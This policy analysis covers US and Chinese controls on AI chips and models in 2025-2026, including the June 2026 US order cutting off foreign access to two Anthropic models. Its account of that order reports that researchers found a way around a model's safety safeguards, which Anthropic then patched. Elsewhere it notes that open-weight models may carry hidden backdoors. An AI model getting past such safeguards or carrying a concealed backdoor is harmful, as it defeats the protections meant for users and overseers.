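US policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, then reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, with 25% going to the government. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government arranged to collect the 25% as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States for testing. Rules issued in January 2026 limited China's supply of a chip to half the amount American customers had bought.

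The Elcano Royal Institute reads the H200 decision as a "moving gap" policy, in which China may buy a chip once the United States has a better one, and the revenue helps pay for the next generation. Early in its term, the Biden administration aimed for a lead of four to five years. Elcano puts the margin at six to 18 months by the time of the H200 decision.

The controls mostly governed where chips were shipped, so Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in Malaysia or Thailand. The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), it restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in countries under a US arms embargo. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard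 Lutnick has wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards.

The rule exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. This exemption may be large. Alibaba, for example, is an online retailer that also trains Qwen4-Max, so someone will have to decide which of its rented servers are used for retail.

Companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil must now apply for licences for advanced chips because American officials see a higher-than-normal risk that the chips will be diverted to China, not because Washington wants to keep Singapore weak.

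Domestic politics also shaped the rule. Commerce runs the chip controls, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this rule after reports that Commerce had ignored smuggling and let billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips reach data centres that Chinese AI companies used. American investigators also suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips to China.

The rule came three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The Korea Times notes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports that China promised "necessary measures" in reply. The meeting was still friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027. When officials adjust chip policy around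 summits, it is hard for anyone to plan, including US partners.

### What do members of Pax Silica get?

Pax Silica is an American-led alliance to secure the supply chains behind AI, from mines to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding Declaration on 12 December 2025. The United Arab Emirates became the ninth signatory, according to Computer Weekly, and India signed in February. In June 2026 a group of European and Latin American countries joined, and *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the European Commission had signed for the EU. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counted 25 signatories by August.

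The main offer in *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) is that signatories will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The signatories also encourage partnership on frontier models, chips, energy, minerals and logistics. The Declaration sets no quantities or dates, and it exempts nobody from export restrictions, although in export control a trusted partner is one that a government exempts from a restriction.

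Members promise to reduce "excessive dependencies", to cooperate on screening investments, and to act against dumping and other "non-market practices". They also say it is important to help each other enforce rules that protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The text never mentions China, but China seems to be the only country that fits all of this.

Pax Silica may also bring some money and services. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that had been appropriated or spent. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* describes Pax Pass, a scheme under which members' AI goods would clear customs faster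 in Panama. The State Department proposed up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system there, but the public funding notice listed the programme's estimated total as $0, possibly for clerical reasons.

Pax Silica members can also endorse a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which favors pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. In June 2026, 35 countries endorsed it, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But that same month, the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut foreigners off from its two newest models. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

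The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes further on security. Its signatories are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the nine US partners had been in the middle group of the Diffusion Rule. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration defines "sensitive technologies" as including goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" ranges from ports to energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories agree to protect both and propose five working groups. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no tariffs,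 trade bans or treaty obligations.

No EU country was among the ten. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments objected to vague definitions, the talk of superintelligence, and risks to their freedom to regulate. The last objection seems the most serious, because a government that accepts such a broad idea of sensitive technology may later come under pressure to restrict its own companies' trade with China. France had already described Pax Silica in June as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to Euronews reporting cited in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026).

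*美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), a machine-written item on the Chinese financial site 金融界, predicted that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign the San Francisco Declaration within days. On 25 November, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, still counted nine partners and complained of an "exclusive small circle".

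Singapore's experience suggests that membership of Pax Silica has so far done little to secure access to chips. Singapore was a founding member, but the day after it signed the San Francisco Declaration, its companies learned that they would need licences for advanced chips. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that Pax Silica separates allies, who would get priority in a crisis, from clients, who only buy. That may be the intention, but neither declaration promises it, and in November the risk of leaks mattered more than membership.

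### Does selling chips create dependence or a competitor?

The case for selling chips to China is as much about software as money. Most AI developers write programs with CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, and those who switch to Huawei's chips have to rewrite and retest a lot of code. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to become addicted to American technology. On this view, a ban helps Huawei by giving it a large market with no foreign competition. Huang, while he ran Nvidia, often pointed out that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years.

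Revenue is also a factor. China supplied about 13% of Nvidia's sales in the financial year to January 2025, and the Elcano Royal Institute thinks Nvidia needs foreign markets because its largest American customers are designing their own chips.

Opponents reply that China lacks compute more than anything else. They can point to the large American lead in computing performance, and to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip ban rather than money. They also doubt that older chips are harmless. If a new chip is three times as fast as an old one, a developer with three times as many old chips has the same total computing power, with a bigger electricity bill. Keeping China's chips one generation behind therefore protects the lead only if the government also limits their number, which is why the cap in the January 2026 rules matters.

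The chips' location also matters. The Elcano Royal Institute expects the first H200s inside China to go to military uses, because a data centre in a country like Malaysia is unsuitable for handling Chinese military secrets.

The dependence argument looks weak for China itself. The Elcano Royal Institute observes that Chinese companies deliberately build systems from several suppliers' chips and can switch within months. Beijing also discouraged its companies from buying the H20 in 2025, just after Washington had allowed it, which makes dependence unlikely. Huang's market-share figures show that Chinese companies will buy local chips when they have to. But because Nvidia could not offer its best chips in those years, the figures don't show that these companies would have bought no local chips if Nvidia had been free to sell everything.

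Revenue is a better argument, though a weaker one while chips are scarce.

The case for selling chips to countries other than China is much stronger, and controls on China may even help it. Bhandari argues that shortages of chips and chip-making machines have kept Chinese companies busy meeting demand at home, so they have passed up markets such as India. If so, a country that the United States refuses may have no good Chinese alternative for now, though it may have one later. The Elcano Royal Institute warns that leaving countries outside Pax Silica gives China an opening. Bhandari adds that buyers like India will want assurances that the United States won't arbitrarily withdraw what it has sold them.

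How much the controls have slowed China affects both sides. If they have slowed it a lot, each H200 sold there is a significant strategic loss for the United States.

### How far up the ladder does this go?

The United States offers other countries chips, and its export packages also include hosted access. The Gulf campus falls between the two, because the chips will be in Abu Dhabi but American companies are to run most of them. Washington will therefore keep more control than it would after an ordinary sale. Revenue flows towards the United States, since the Emirates pay for data centres there and the American government takes a cut of H200 sales.

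The United States has offered other countries almost no access to model weights or training methods, and almost no say in how American AI is developed. The Diffusion Rule would have let American companies send model weights to close allies without a licence and required one for everyone else, but it never took effect, and neither the export programme nor Pax Silica promises weights to anyone. The San Francisco Declaration lists knowledge among the things its signatories should protect, so they are more likely to discuss guarding training methods than sharing them. Its working groups will cover innovation policy, the adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and security. None of them gives a partner a say in what American companies train, or in whether Washington will let that partner use the resulting models.

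## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to two AI models?

In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models already in use around the world. Their developer, Anthropic, had to withdraw them from everyone, including Americans. Until then the government had controlled chip exports and briefly planned to control exports of model weights, but it had let companies decide who could use the models they hosted.

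### Three days on the market

Anthropic had itself restricted access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model to a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that by early June about 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had access through an invitation-only programme called Project Glasswing. Few foreign governments had access to the model. At first only a handful of countries, including Britain, could even evaluate it, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026).

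Mythos also changed the administration's policy. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to let the government examine their models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

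On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters sent many requests about cyberattacks and biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners, who were to use it to defend networks. American and British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

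Then the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of those safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it did. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

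Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it called the order a misunderstanding and said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards that can't be bypassed, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. A senior administration official blamed Anthropic, saying its "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust, according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

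### "Trusted partners"

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Evian in France the following week. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and that the United States was starting to use AI as a weapon against its allies. *‘Making China the elephant in the room’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also quotes Matt Pearl, an American analyst, who thought the French president was courting Beijing to remind Washington that France had other options.

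On the sidelines of the summit, delegates asked Lutnick about exemptions for a limited number of "trusted partners". Diplomats told Reuters that these might be countries or companies (The Star, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). The EU wanted access to Mythos to study what it could do to banks, and no bank in Europe had it. The summit was not expected to produce a statement on the idea.

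Lutnick used the phrase again ten days later, in a second letter dated 26 June, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) says that an annex to the letter listed them. The organisations Anthropic could now supply were American. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* cites a count of more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, so a German engineer at a listed American company could use the model again. But no allied government appears to have got anything from the Evian talks at this stage.

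Fable 5 stayed off for four more days. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back for users worldwide on 1 July. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also made several promises to the US government:

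- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt warnings about serious misuse or ways around the safeguards
- staff and a significant amount of compute for government testing and research
- its reports on hostile users before it publishes them.

These promises give Washington a larger role in Anthropic's work than it had before, and a larger role than any other government has. Some of what Washington learns will concern foreigners. Anthropic had already decided to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, and any foreign ministry that uses the model has to accept that.

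### Why was the order legally new?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips or chip-making equipment to specific customers in China. Nobody had previously used one to keep a product from all foreigners.

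The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department put temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other comes from a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

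It isn't obvious that these powers cover AI models. Export law applies to goods, software and "technology", which means information people need to develop, produce or use something else. The drawings for a jet engine are technology because a factory needs them to build the engine. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name anything that people need Mythos to make or use. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule had avoided this problem by directly controlling the files that contain a model's weights. The official definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before models like Mythos existed.

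Treating remote use as an export was a bigger change. When a customer in Toronto queries Fable, the customer receives an answer, but the weights stay in the data centre. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Cloud companies built their businesses on that view. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also raises the question of whether a company that merely hosts a model has "exported" anything.

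The government could respond with a narrower reading of the letter, which Mayer Brown suggests. If a model can write a working cyberattack, its output is itself dangerous, and that output does cross the border. This reading would limit the precedent to models with such abilities. But the letter was written more broadly, and it restricted a Canadian lawyer using Fable to summarise documents as much as a spy using it to plan an attack.

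The worldwide ban is the hardest part of the order to defend. Export law already treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is how the order reached Anthropic's own foreign staff. But the regulation concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign spies would want these models but finds no precedent for extending the rule to every foreign person. Officials could reply that a Chinese agent can open an account from anywhere under a false name, but the agent could just as easily pretend to be American, and the order didn't restrict Americans.

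In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026), members of Congress also asked whether the department, in making its decision, had followed the 2018 act's requirements to consult other agencies and notify the public. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no such interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

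Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington to have the order struck down, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his powers (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises the complaint). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Press coverage of the suit seems to end with its filing. Judges are usually reluctant to decide whether an order was lawful once it is no longer in force, although they sometimes do so when the government could easily repeat it. No court is known to have ruled on whether using a hosted model is an export, and a future Commerce Secretary could send the same letter to any American developer.

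### Control without an export ban

On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of customers, whose identities it had shared with the government, would get them at first. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026). It got permission for a general release on 8 July. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) concludes from OpenAI's case that the administration was not singling out Anthropic.

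The executive order's voluntary framework was supposed to create a regular process for such decisions. Officials reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the framework exempts open-weight models made by American companies. If so, the review applies to hosted models, which a company can withdraw, but not to American open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The exemption makes some sense because the strongest American models are not open-weight.

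*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. The government now influences which tests a model must pass, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Conner's think tank regularly criticizes Trump, and some of the abuses he describes are hypothetical, such as giving a new model to one political party before an election. He also grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His description of the process is convincing, because a company that has seen a rival lose its best products in one evening will probably agree to whatever the government asks, even without a formal order.

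Allies had little influence over this. NATO held a summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc reported beforehand that access to American models would dominate informal conversations there but barely appear on the official agenda. American agencies, including the National Security Agency, were by then testing Mythos for both cyber defence and digital espionage, so allies had reason to want it for protection and some reason to worry about who else was using it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO could benefit from the same abilities as its adversaries if it moved first. Most members would need American permission or an invitation from an American company to use those abilities.

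The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic's selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). The export ban accounts for less than three weeks of that wait. After 30 June, the law allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to any foreign organisation without a licence. But the company had restored access only to American organisations, and said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to partners at home and abroad. It is unclear how much of the remaining delay came from Anthropic's caution and how much from the US government. Foreign applicants can't easily tell which of the two is holding up their access, and have no right of appeal in either case.

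In October the AI testing framework was still secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists three things that outsiders did not know about it: which models it covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The third matters most to an ally. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November).

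The department has since found a less contentious way to control remote use, at least for chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) classifies the November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies as a control on what the buyer does with the chips. The licence applies to hardware, which export law clearly covers, so officials do not have to argue that renting a computer is an export. The rule does not cover hosted models.

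As of early December 2026, foreigners need no American licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic and OpenAI sell newer models to the public. The United States has published no rule setting out which future models foreign governments will be able to use, or how soon.

### What was Washington trying to do?

Commentators have suggested several motives for the June order. Four of them lead to different predictions about who would lose access, for how long, and what would restore it.

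| Motive | Who should lose access | For how long | What should restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Anyone likely to pass the model to China, but not close allies | While the model is ahead of China's | Checks on who uses it and where |
| Fear of cyberattack | Everyone the government hasn't vetted, including Americans | Until the safeguards improve | Better safeguards, with network defenders first in line |
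| A dispute with Anthropic | Anthropic's customers only | Until the company gives in | Concessions by Anthropic, perhaps on military use |
| Leverage over allies | Allied governments and companies | Until the allies pay | Concessions by allied governments |
| What happened | All foreigners on paper, and everyone in practice | 14 days for listed American organisations, 18 for the controls as a whole | A new filter, and promises to the US government |

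China does not seem to have been the government's main concern, although the letter mentions it. Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that officials feared the models could end up with military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. But the government began by locking out Britain and Japan, both founding members of Pax Silica, and it lifted the controls in June, when Mythos 5 was still far ahead of any model anyone could download. That lead lasted until about November, when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Britain's AI Security Institute judged comparable. Anthropic's published promises also contain nothing about checking customers' nationality. Rivalry with China even gives Washington a reason not to restrict access for long, because RANE warned that such restrictions could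 help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

Fear of cyberattack explains these events better. A report of a weakness prompted the order, and the government lifted the order after Anthropic dealt with the weakness. In between, American network defenders and infrastructure companies regained access to their model before the public did. The handling of GPT-5.6 also fits this explanation, since OpenAI withheld it from unvetted Americans and foreigners alike.

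There are two problems with this account. First, Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. If that is right, the ban took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, though it says the government's own testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong. Second, a way around Fable's safeguards is a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders who already had a version without most of those safeguards. Axios notes that the loss weakened allies' cyber defences, which a government worried about attacks should want to strengthen.

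Export law may explain some of this. It lets the Commerce Department stop a company from supplying foreigners, but doesn't let it recall a product from Americans. An official who wanted Fable off the market at once could get the same result by banning foreign users and relying on Anthropic's inability to tell them from Americans. Nobody has shown that Lutnick reasoned this way. But when OpenAI cooperated two weeks later, the government vetted customers, and nationality seems to have mattered much less.

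The most popular alternative explanation is the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, and there is plenty of evidence of that quarrel. In February and March Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled this unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as writing that an "empty invocation of national security" did not give the government a free hand to retaliate. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she described the government's evidence as "slim". The ruling covers the Pentagon's blacklist, not the June export order, but it makes a hostile motive for that order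 more plausible.

If hostility had been the main reason, though, OpenAI should have been free to release GPT-5.6 as it liked, and the settlement should have addressed the military uses that started the quarrel. The reported terms instead deal with testing, safeguards and cooperation, although Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying, vaguely, that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The quarrel better explains how the government acted than why. The government sent OpenAI a request, but it sent Anthropic a legal order on a Friday evening, with a threat of prosecution and no details. Anthropic evidently thought personal relations mattered, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed in the background during the talks to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz.

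US officials more likely discovered the leverage that the cutoff gave them than set out to create it, a sequence Farrell and Newman also describe in finance. The Evian talks looked like the start of a bargain, because allies were asking for exemptions that only Washington could grant. But there is no report of an allied government conceding anything before 30 June, and Fable 5 came back to customers in every allied country at once. A government that had planned to trade exemptions for concessions would be unlikely to give up its strongest leverage within two weeks of the first enquiries.

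The United States has kept its leverage over foreign access since the order ended, mostly for models like Mythos 5. Foreigners got the filtered public model back on the same day as Americans. They waited longer for the version with fewer safeguards, which is more useful to a security agency, and the US government helped decide who got it. This does not match what Grieco's formula would predict if the United States resented its allies' gains, since nothing in the letters or the reported talks suggests that anyone feared a safer Britain or a richer Canada. The stated fear was that the models would leak to China or Russia. The leak calculation in the theory of relative gains fits that better, except that in June 2026 the government did not estimate the risk separately for each ally. It put all of them in the same group as its adversaries, then spent the summer separating them.

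## What does China share, and what does it hold back?

While the US government was deciding which foreigners could use Mythos 5, Chinese companies kept publishing models that anyone could download. They shared more with foreigners than the leading American developers did, and China's leaders say that AI should be shared. But in 2026 the Chinese government tightened its control over the people, companies and methods behind those models, and in October it proposed export controls on the models too.

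### Models that anyone can download

The current run of Chinese releases began in January 2025, when DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that reasoned step by step about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter or resell the model for free. Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax all released strong open-weight models later that year. DeepSeek released V4's weights in April 2026 and also rented out access to the model at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 4.7. ORF Middle East, a think tank, cites an American government estimate that V4 was about eight months behind the frontier.

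Developers can use OpenRouter to send requests to many companies' models. ORF Middle East reports that Chinese models handled over 45% of the service's weekly traffic in April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024, and that the phone maker Xiaomi alone had three times OpenAI's share.

These figures probably overstate China's position. OpenAI's large customers mostly buy from OpenAI or Microsoft directly, so OpenRouter doesn't count their use, and OpenRouter's own users tend to shop around. Its figures also measure text processed, not revenue. If every Chinese model cost a seventh as much as every other model, 45% of the traffic would bring in only about 10% of the revenue. On the other hand, OpenRouter misses everyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Nobody knows how many people do that, because they don't have to report it.

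### Why give a model away?

A Chinese start-up with no sales staff abroad can quickly reach foreign programmers by publishing a good model. Publishing also helps it hire. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that giving work away earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people.

The chip shortage is another reason for Chinese developers to release their weights. A company that hosts a popular model needs enough chips for all its users, and American export controls have made good chips scarce in China. When a firm in Brazil downloads the weights, it runs the model on its own chips, quite possibly Nvidia ones that the developer could not have bought. The firm also keeps its data out of China, which many foreign customers insist on. A developer can also get these benefits by having a foreign company host its model. In April 2026, Alibaba arranged for the American company Fireworks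 AI to host Qwen 3.6 Plus on Western computers.

The drawback of publishing a model is that anyone can host it and undercut its developer. This may be why Alibaba, which has a large cloud business to protect, kept Qwen4-Max closed. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores slightly higher than Qwen4-Max. Both companies are Chinese and face the same rival, so China's position in the race can't explain why they chose differently.

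The Chinese state also benefits from open releases. Chinese firms get models that American officials cannot switch off. A foreign government that runs a Chinese model on its own computers has less to fear from an American cut-off, so Washington loses some leverage. Programmers abroad build tools around the models they know, and those tools can become standards.

Open weights give Beijing little leverage, though foreign users still depend on Chinese developers to some extent. ORF Middle East points out that developers keep their training data and methods secret even when they publish the weights, so a model that a customer fully controls could still contain a hidden backdoor or bias.

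### What Beijing promises other countries

Xi Jinping opened the 2026 World AI Conference by calling on countries to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". In November, he urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026).

In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. Chinese official texts have taken this line since. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. China then promised ten training workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. In July 2025 Premier Li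 Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively planned for Shanghai.

Most of the firm commitments in these texts are to courses and meetings. The resolution isn't binding, and neither it nor the 2023 initiative commits China to give anyone a set number of chips, a closed model or a say in what Chinese companies train. The most valuable thing developing countries have received is the open-weight models, which companies published for their own reasons and on the same terms for Germany as for Kenya.

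Free weights are also less useful to countries without chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up 2.8 terabytes and have to fit into fast memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 35 of them just to hold the model. A cooperation organisation that supplied computing power would therefore give these countries something they can't download.

### From company sales to the models themselves

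Beijing first tightened its control over companies and people. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), moved from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta bought it for $2 billion. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo the purchase, even though Manus had left China. ORF Middle East describes the order as an unprecedented use of China's foreign-investment review against a completed AI deal.

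The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from 8 July, describes new rules in early June on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. Officials were also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export law. The newspaper separately reported that China had extended travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms. Engineers who emigrate take with them knowledge of training methods that published weights don't reveal.

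Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended the talks, which sources said covered both closed and open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence and restricting who could fund start-ups. They had not settled the scope or decided whether to act.

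Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against China. The United States also banned foreign use of Mythos and Fable during that month, which gave Beijing a recent example it could follow.

A group of Chinese legal experts had already proposed three levels of control in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the state would keep the most sensitive frontier models from public release or confine them to China. If Beijing had adopted this proposal in July, it might well have ended the publication of China's best models. Instead, nine days after the Reuters report, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and announced the model would be open-weight.

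### The October proposal

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the Chinese documents, sets out three tests for a restricted model. It is enough to meet any one of them:

- the developer used at least 10^26 calculations to train it, the figure the Biden administration had used in its Diffusion Rule
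- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above 2 trillion parameters, though the ministries named none. The first two tests will cover more models as developers build larger ones, just as CoCom's limits came to cover more computers. The third test covers only the top ten models, so a model can drop off that list simply because others overtake it. Officials will have to decide which rankings to use and whether three versions of one American model count as three of the ten.

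A Chinese company's obligations would depend on how it supplied the model:

| What the company wants to do | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a direct link to their software | No export licence |
| Run a restricted model in its own data centre abroad | A licence, which may be automatic |
| Publish the weights of a new restricted model | A licence, which may be automatic |
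| Install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | A licence |
| Export a model trained on "core data", the Chinese legal term for data vital to national security and the economy | Banned |

A bank in Jakarta that wants a large Chinese model can still subscribe to one online, or download one that is already public, since the draft doesn't cover technology in the public domain. If the bank wants the developer to install a closed model in the bank's own building, the developer will need Beijing's permission.

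*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the same distinction between offering a service and transferring the technology. Washington did not make this distinction in June, when it treated remote use of a model as an export. China's approach is what one would expect from a state that wants revenue and influence without creating competitors. The exception is that it also gives new open-weight models an easy route to release, although nobody can withdraw them afterward.

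An automatic licence may be a compromise, since companies can keep publishing while the ministry learns in advance what they plan to release and can make licences harder to get later. The draft has tiers, as the legal experts proposed, but its top tier is milder than theirs. The draft bans exports because of the data behind a model, or because an agent serves defence or other sensitive government work, but not because a model is too capable.

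The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one of the ministry's concerns was AI that writes and modifies malicious software by itself. The concern is sensible, but the draft lets a company sell foreigners access to such a model without an export licence. The draft therefore does more to keep the technology under Chinese control than to prevent foreigners from using its dangerous abilities.

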